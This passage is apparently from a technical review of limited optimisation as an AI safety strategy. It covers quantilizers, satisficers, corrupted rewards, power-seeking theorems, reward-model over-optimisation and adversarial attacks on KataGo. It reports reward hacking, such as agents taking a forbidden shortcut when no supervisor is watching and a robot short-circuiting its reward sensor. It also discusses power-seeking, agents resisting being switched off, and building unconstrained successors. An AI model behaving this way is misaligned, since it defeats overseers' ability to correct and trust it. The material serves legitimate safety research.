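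The theorem is alarming only if the numbers are far more extreme. The information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. But if one outcome in a billion is safe and each is attainable one time in a billion, the minimum information needed is less than 2 gigabytes. It reaches a terabyte per outcome only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion.

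The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value. The minimum then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that reaching a group may be as hard as reaching a single outcome, which is true if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if a group is as broad as "the lights stay on", a capable agent can nearly always reach some member of it, so a is close to 1 and the long list of alternatives is unnecessary. Whether the theorem applies to real AI systems therefore depends largely on how well they generalise from people's examples of good and bad outcomes.

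The proof also assumes that the designer's values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, although people's preferences are mostly about things they know to be possible. It further assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues think correcting the proxy while the agent works is a promising solution, but they leave the question of when this would succeed to future research. They also note that many AI systems stop learning before people use them and do not explicitly maximise a score while in use.

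### A little optimisation can help

The same flawed proxy score may be useful to an agent that pursues it less hard. Marklund and colleagues start the agent with an even mixture of the best plans available to someone with no information. The agent then changes the plans' probabilities to increase the expected proxy score, but is penalised for moving away from the original mixture. To strike the best balance, it multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

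They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the uninformed baseline, as long as the starting plans are not always equally good. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true values plus random noise, so a slight preference for plans with high proxy scores also slightly favours good plans.

The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law" and describes the outcomes as valuable, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny. It does not provide a way to find the right λ. The noise in the proof is also unrelated to what the designer values, so the result gives no guarantee for a particular proxy with a serious loophole.

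### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the US, proposed an agent with a firmer limit, called a "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take in the situation, weighted by how likely they are to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

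If the trusted distribution gives an action a probability of p, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most p/q, because it discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it would do, and adding up the results, gives the bound:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

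The calculation works for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a disastrous plan at most 1 time in 100. It reaches that limit when all the disastrous plans score in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser chooses a disastrous plan whenever one scores highest, which could be every time.

Selecting more strictly brings diminishing returns if the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve. Each tenfold cut in q raises the average score by less than the previous cut did, but still raises the limit on risk tenfold.

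| Fraction of plans kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | No limit |

The penalty that Marklund and colleagues use gives no such protection against an extreme score. Suppose a disastrous plan has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a proxy score of 20, while every other plan scores 0. With λ at 1, the penalised agent multiplies the odds of that plan by about 485 million and chooses it almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it 1 time in 100, however high its score.

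### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If 1 in 100 ordinary plans is disastrous, setting q to 0.01 gives no protection. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) gives a reason to hope that disasters are rarer than that. People who write an objective may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The failures missing from the objective should therefore be ones that people rarely cause.

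MIRI gives the example of an AI system tasked with reducing cancer rates, which it could do by making people die of something else first. If that plan has a very low probability under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if a badly written objective gives it a high score.

An AI company would probably have to estimate the distribution from records of human behaviour. The bound then applies to the estimate, errors included. If the estimate gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a dangerous plan that people would choose 1 time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose it as often as 1 time in 10.

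The limit also applies to rare good actions. If a person would think of a brilliant treatment for cancer 1 time in a billion, the same quantilizer chooses it at most 1 time in 10 million, whereas a maximiser with the right objective would choose it every time. The online reference entry *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build.

### Many choices in a row

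An agent that makes many choices can still be likely to cause a disaster. If each choice carries the full 1-in-100 risk, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent choices is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for someone who always draws from the trusted distribution.

The risk is greater when individually harmless steps combine to cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, each of which a person would take 1 time in 100. A person acting normally would complete the sequence 1 time in 10 billion. But if each step happens to be the highest-scoring 1 per cent of what the agent could do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately takes all five every time. If it instead drew a complete five-step plan from the top 1 per cent of ordinary plans, it would carry out the sequence at most 1 time in 100 million, but it could no longer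 select the best action at every step.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated choices, assuming that the hidden harms are independent. Its method for computing the agent's policy has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of limited optimisation is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. The independence assumption excludes cases like the five-step disaster, where the harm comes from the combination of steps.

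### When the reward signal is wrong

An agent may also receive false information about how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that learn from partly corrupt rewards. They describe an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. They also describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

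If any state of the world might be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well, because every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. At least half of the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more, and so on.

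A maximiser can still fail almost completely under these assumptions. With 2,000 states, two of which may be corrupt, its average loss can be 0.9995 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen even if the agent knows that some rewards are false and tries to maximise the true reward. If it can't tell which rewards are false, it still settles on whichever state looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

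Everitt and colleagues instead let the agent visit every state, list those with an observed reward of at least δ, and pick one at random to stay in. Suppose k of the N states are corrupt. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, and at most k of those are worthless, so the average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which limits the loss to

1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

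With two corrupt states out of 2,000, the threshold is 0.968. More than 60 states qualify, and the average loss is at most about 0.06. This agent resembles Simon's satisficer but chooses at random among the acceptable options. The random choice protects it, just as checking suppliers in random order protected the buyer from a faked test score.

Choosing at random between states can protect an agent better than choosing at random between actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes picks an action at random will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. An agent that picks at random between the two states will choose the good one half the time. Everitt and colleagues also devised a version for agents that have to keep moving between states to earn rewards,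 but it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

Better information can remove the need for this restraint, because maximising was harmful here only because the agent lacked a reliable objective. The robot in the shower might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can work out all the true rewards if it can check each state's reward from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2k different places. With more than 2k places, at most k of the reports can be false, so the majority must be right. If the agent then maximises true reward, its average loss shrinks towards zero.

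### Steering towards a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. Jobst Heitzig, a German mathematician, and colleagues have developed "aspiration-based" agents, which aim for an expected total score, or a range of totals, and have no reason to exceed it.

Such an agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. Suppose a trading agent has a target profit of 60. It could make between 0 and 40 after one action, and between 50 and 200 after another. It takes the second action and keeps 60 as its target. If the target were 45, which is outside both ranges, it could toss a coin to choose the action, then aim for 40 after the first or 50 after the second, which gives an expected profit of 45.

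The agent has to adjust its target after a chance event. Suppose the second action leads with equal probability to a poor market, where the agent could make 0 to 100, or a good one, where it could make 100 to 300. Averaging the two ranges gives 50 to 200. The target of 60 is one-fifteenth of the way up that range, so the agent aims one-fifteenth of the way up the range for whichever market it reaches. Its new target is about 7 in the poor market and 113 in the good one, which average 60. If the agent's model is right and the original target was achievable, the expected total equals the target.

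The agent can usually reach its target in many ways, and the designer can add rules for choosing among them, such as preferring plans with predictable results or few side effects. The protection comes from these rules, because a destructive plan could also hit the target of exactly 60. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model. In the simplest version, the agent has to work out the profit-maximising plan to find the top of its range, although it doesn't carry that plan out.

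A modest goal can still lead to conflict with people. An agent designed to be as certain as possible of making a fixed number of paperclips is maximising a probability, and removing anyone who might switch it off could raise that probability. An agent whose target is an expected number of paperclips gains nothing from extra certainty once it has a plan that meets the target. It would have a reason to interfere with people only if it couldn't reach the target otherwise, so the designer needs to set a target that ordinary actions can achieve.

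### Making novelty look dangerous

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, let the agent maximise most of the time but change what it believes about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new.

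The design also needs one or more mentors, who may be human operators or AI systems that the designer trusts. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of its future average reward falls to −1 or below. Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns probability p to its reward being −999 from now on. Its expected reward is then at most 1 − 1,000p, so a 1-in-500 chance is enough for a mentor to take over.

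The agent sees such chances in new situations because it starts by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these environments behave normally until a certain event happens, then give −L forever. The agent's experience cannot rule them out if the event has never happened. Events that are easier to describe need shorter programs, so the agent gives the danger more weight.

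Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for a fixed constant C, the maximising part of the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. So if the mentors never cause a simply described catastrophe, the agent won't either, even if the designer hasn't listed it as dangerous.

The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. A mentor takes control for a while at random moments, which become rarer over time, so that the agent can learn from the result. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T raised to any power above two-thirds. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 10,000 of the first million steps (1 per cent) and 1 million of the first billion (0.1 per cent).

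The constants can be very large, though. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of more than 10^30. The proved limit on how many times the agent calls a mentor out of caution is proportional to L. The true number may be much lower, but for harms that take many bits to describe, the proof does not rule out an agent that hands over control for an astronomically long time.

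Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer could run the agent exactly as they define it. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Could a satisficer build a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection to satisficing itself. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of at least 0.5, and pressing a button to make one paperclip is enough. It could press the button, or it could turn itself into a maximiser, which would press the button as part of making as many paperclips as possible. Both plans meet the target, and the definition of satisficing gives no reason to prefer the harmless one.

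The argument applies to an agent that can build a maximiser and has no rule for choosing among adequate plans, but it does not show that such an agent will build one. Armstrong also complains more broadly that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The result depends on the order of the search, as it does for Simon's decision maker, who takes the first acceptable option. An agent that starts with simple plans presses the button, while one that starts by looking for general-purpose methods might find the maximiser.

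MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the trusted distribution includes delegating to a maximiser 1 time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 1 time in 10,000. This protection depends on such delegation being rare in the trusted distribution. A distribution based on office workers in 2015 would hardly include it, but one based on AI engineers might include it often, because their job is to build powerful agents. The quantilizer's limit would then offer little protection.

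### Do limited agents seek power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficers and some quantilizers, as well as maximisers, tend to seek power. Seeking power here means moving to situations from which an agent could achieve many different goals, which usually requires staying active and keeping options open.

The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent's objective scores these three outcomes 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser survives under four of the six possible orders, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

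A satisficer with a target of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes that score 10 and 5. Under two of the six orders, death scores 0, so the satisficer always survives. Under the other four, it survives half the time. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time, the same rate as the maximiser and as an agent that ignores the scores and picks an outcome at random.

The general theorem compares two sets of options, one of which contains n copies of the other in a precise sense. Reshuffling any objective's scores among the options gives a family of objectives. In that family, at least n times as many objectives make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller one. If staying active leaves an agent with 500 times as many options as shutting down, most of these objectives make it at least as likely to stay active as to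 shut down. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, and for quantilizers that start by giving every option the same probability.

That last condition matters because a uniform distribution is very different from the human-like one that Taylor had in mind. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options and 900 of them involve gaining extra power. A quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities chooses one of those 900 nine times out of ten, averaged over reshuffled objectives. If people would choose any of the 900 only 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour, with q = 0.01, chooses one at most 1 time in 100 under any objective. The theorem doesn't contradict Taylor's bound, but it shows how much a quantilizer's safety depends on the trusted distribution.

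The theorem also counts possible objectives regardless of how likely designers are to choose them. A designer might deliberately pick one of the minority that favour shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli name cases where the result does not apply or is no cause for concern, such as an agent whose goals match people's interests, or one whose behaviour does not change when its objective does. They are also less worried when changing the objective affects only the agent's immediate actions and not the final outcome.

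The agent's competence matters here, as it does in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach any of them will leave the room under most objectives. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave because it explored too poorly to find the rewards outside. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to produce this tendency more strongly.

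Their broadest theorem covers any rule that chooses between options solely by their expected scores. This includes Simon's kind of satisficing if the agent chooses at random among acceptable options. The theorem does not cover an aspiration-based agent that also avoids side effects, because that agent uses information beyond the scores. Such an agent could still seek power if its measure of side effects did not count the power it gained.

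## Experiments on AI systems under pressure, attack and change

Marklund and colleagues proved that pursuing a flawed proxy gently can help an agent even when pursuing it hard would harm it, but they gave no way to find the point where pursuing it starts to do more harm than good. Researchers can look for that point in AI language models, because developers routinely optimise them for a proxy.

The proxy is usually a reward model, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers use it in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

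### A score that rises and then falls

Having people judge thousands of answers is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it choose between pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of its answers.

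The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by how far the answers had moved from those of the original language model. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed the formula

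gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at a d of 2, which takes about 148 answers.

| Answers per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
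| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Six answers give nearly three-quarters of the possible gain, and going well past the peak reduces that gain only slightly at first. Over-optimisation in this setting causes a slow decline, unlike the sudden loss that defines brittleness. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar formula, with β × log d in place of β × d.

The optimiser's curse explains only part of this pattern. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Their ratio would be the multiplier that Smith and Winkler use to shrink estimates. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding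 length beyond the point where people prefer it. Strong optimisation exposes this fault in the objective. Larger proxies and more data both reduced the problem.

Gao and colleagues found that a more capable language model did not make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. But neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can. The gold model also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what they really want.

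*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer who could see the gold score would stop training at the peak. Many developers instead penalise the language model for moving away from its original answers. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from those answers. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

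More recent work relates the stopping point to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the average improvement in true quality for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit. If p is 0.01, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the highest possible improvement from 2.5σ to 4.5σ.

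Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, ln M alone fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under either formula. They recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM). In best-of-n sampling, this would mean increasing the number of answers roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. They have yet to test the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

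Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with fresh preference data and a new reward model, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

### Softer and more cautious selection

A developer can also rely less on the top score instead of sampling fewer answers. In "soft" best-of-n, the developer draws one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). Marklund and colleagues gave their penalised agent the same weighting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose λ. It proves that for several selection methods, including ordinary best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as the pressure increases.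 A developer with some true scores can therefore find the best setting with a simple numerical search.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the 5 per cent it scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. If 10 answers are drawn, the one with the highest proxy score has a 40 per cent chance of coming from this group, and if 50 are drawn, the chance is 92 per cent. From about 50 answers upwards, soft selection with the best λ gave a true score about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n.

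They also trained small reward models on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. A well-chosen λ kept the true score at its peak in cases where it had risen and then fallen. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy. The method cannot help a developer who has only the proxy, because it needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a better but more expensive judge.

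Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a "pessimistic" rule under which an answer's chance of selection grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and answers below the cut-off are never chosen. Like a quantilizer, the rule limits how much more likely any answer can become. They proved that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee a better result from a reward model with the same average error. The rule's guarantee also holds however many answers the developer samples, whereas ordinary best-of-n eventually gets worse as the number of samples grows.

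They compared the two rules on mathematics and science questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking one answer at random.

| Test and rule | 1.4-billion reward model | 2-billion | 3-billion | 7-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| School maths, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
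| College-style maths and chemistry, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| College-style maths and chemistry, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| Competition maths, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| Competition maths, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, by up to 6.7 points, and never did worse by more than 1 point. It therefore protected against larger losses while giving up little performance, but many of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting for each case but always gave best-of-n the full 8,192 answers. A developer who sampled fewer answers would probably have avoided some of best-of-n's losses.

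### A robot with a faulty simulator

In the language-model experiments, the proxy objective is wrong. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, instead kept the scoring rule the same and made the model of the world wrong. Their simulated robot arm handles objects near obstacles and human hands. An AI system proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best score for safety and progress.

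The experiment tested three faults in the simulator. One added random errors, typically 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Across 60 tasks, a robot that carried out the first proposed movement completed 43.8 per cent of attempts safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 per cent.

| Selection method | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
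|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators (average) | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The optimisation was equally strong in the last two rows, so the difference between them comes from the faults in the simulator. These faults removed about half the gain in safe completions and most of the reduction in rule-breaking, but choosing among 75 movements was still slightly better on average than not choosing.

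On some tasks, however, choosing from more candidates made results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completions on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82 per cent with 30 candidates to 70 per cent with 75, and rule-breaking rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the effect clearly, so they are not typical.

Soft selection modestly raised safe completions, from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent with an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent with one that responded too strongly. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of choosing, and no single setting was best for every fault.

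A safety filter did not solve the problem either. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the best progress score. With errors in object positions, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter and were chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A larger set contains more movements that look safe only because the simulator is wrong, and no rule based on the same predictions can distinguish them from movements that are safe.

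### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

The robot's simulator had faults that nobody was trying to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues deliberately looked for faults in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo by having it play against KataGo repeatedly.

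The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can easily beat the attacker. Its main tactic was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the tactic and used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

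KataGo had the correct objective, winning, but it evaluated one kind of position wrongly. Self-play probably contributed, because a program that learns from games against itself gets little practice in positions that neither side tries to create. Average results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For each one, they trained a new attacker.

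| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of ring positions | 91% |
| Several rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

In these 2024 tests, some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defences had worked against particular versions of the trick but not against the trick in general.

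Neither study tested whether a less optimised player would have resisted better. Suppose a satisficing version of KataGo played any move it rated as having at least an 80 per cent chance of winning. Its evaluation would be just as mistaken, so while the attacker surrounded the ring, almost any move would pass the threshold and little would favour the one that saved its stones. Its less predictable moves might stop the ring from forming, but it would also lose more games against ordinary opponents. A player with a lower target still needs to recognise the danger, as amateurs do.

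### Retraining language models on small grid tasks

KataGo's opponents chose the conditions it faced, but in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments from 2017, the designers set them in advance. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these environments to text so that language models could move around them. They then used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks.

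One task, Distributional Shift, tests robustness to change. The agent must reach a goal without touching lava, and the lava is in a different place in the test than in training. Before training, every model scored about −50 or worse, where a near-perfect score is about 40. Training raised the scores steadily at every model size, and the test scores closely followed the training scores. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, much larger models that had not trained on the task, averaged only −34 and −7. Here, optimising for the task made agents better at handling a change in conditions. This is evidence against any simple rule that optimised systems are brittle, although the task tests only one kind of change on a small map.

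Two other tasks have a visible score, which the agent is trained to increase, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is supposed to avoid a shortcut at all times, but taking it lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The table gives approximate results for the largest model, whose training on these tasks ended before its scores had fully settled.

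| Task | Visible score, before and after training | Hidden score, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | −63 to 40 | −63 to 25 |
| Boat Race | −35 to 22 | −29 to 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao emphasise that training opened a gap between the scores. Training also raised the hidden scores considerably, because the untrained models did so poorly. But the agents ended up taking the shortcut when nobody was watching, and stepping back and forth across a single arrow.

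The visible score in Boat Race gives an agent little reason to complete laps rather than go back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the task, earned 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. The trained agents went back and forth and earned almost as many visible points, 22. The objective is at fault, and a satisficer with a visible target of 20 would accept either behaviour.

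In the fourth task, Island Navigation, the problem was instead too little successful optimisation. The visible score matches what the designers want, yet most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ends the attempt. Each step loses a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. Reaching the goal would have scored far more. One run of the largest model learned to do this and scored about 45, while the others got stuck on a poor strategy.

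Çağatan and Zhao trace these failures to exploration. A language model can interpret the grid well enough to find a nearby reward almost immediately, and training then reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried anything better. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None of these reliably fixed the problem. Simon's satisficer would get stuck in much the same way by accepting the first option that looked good enough.

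An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a task that tests whether agents let people switch them off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it. The model might have behaved quite differently if the switch had looked different.

### Does more varied training help?

One common answer to distribution shift is to train a system on a wider range of conditions, and the reward-model experiments give some support for this. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and tested the resulting proxies on 128 other prompts. The best achievable gold score kept rising as training prompts were added, but more and more slowly. Because the amount of data rose together with its variety, the experiment doesn't show how much variety contributed.

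Earlier results from Gao and colleagues suggest that new data helps more than extra training on old data. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Wider training may be less useful against changes that nobody has anticipated. In the position paper *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that training hard on a list of anticipated situations can make a system more brittle in all the others, because it learns to treat the assumptions behind the list as true. They doubt that a self-driving system trained only on American roads could cope in Britain the way human drivers do. They contrast such training with biological evolution, in which different kinds of organism keep appearing and new conditions eliminate those that cannot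 cope. Zebra mussels, for example, evolved in Europe but spread rapidly through the American Great Lakes.

No experiment supports this argument, and the mussels are a selected example, since species that die out on arrival attract little attention. A fair test would need conditions that the system's designers had not seen or thought of, chosen by someone else and kept secret until training was over. The gridworlds result only partly fits the argument. Training protected the agents from moved lava, but the task's designers had planned that change, so the result provides no evidence about unplanned ones.

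### Holding a quantity at a set level

A developer can also give an AI system a target instead of a score to maximise. *BioBlue* (2025), by Pihlakas and colleagues, tested how language models respond to such targets. In the simulations, a model makes a long series of decisions and receives feedback after each one. In some tasks it has to keep a quantity near a set level, as an animal keeps its body temperature steady, and too much is as bad as too little. In others it has to balance several objectives at once.

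The models often handled these tasks correctly at first, and in some runs they did so to the end. In other runs, they began to increase a quantity without limit or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest, and they usually did not recover. These failures were most common in tasks with several objectives, and a short test would have missed many of them.

Pihlakas and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fall back on maximising a single objective. The pattern fits, but it could have other causes, such as a tendency to repeat recent actions. Either way, describing a target in a prompt does not turn a language model into a satisficer. In Heitzig and colleagues' aspiration-based agents, the target is part of the procedure that selects each action, so the agents cannot drift from it in this way as long as their model of the world is right.

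### Maximising one objective and setting thresholds for the rest

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximises one objective of a language model, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It does this each time the model chooses the next piece of text, without retraining the model. A secondary objective gets only as much weight as it needs to reach its threshold, and no weight if the text would reach it anyway.

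The case for a threshold comes from a small test with a reward model that scores harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90 per cent of answers harmless once the score passed −12, which suggests there is often little to gain from raising the score further. But as many as one in ten answers above the threshold may be harmful. SITAlign applies the threshold to the expected score, so individual answers can fall below it.

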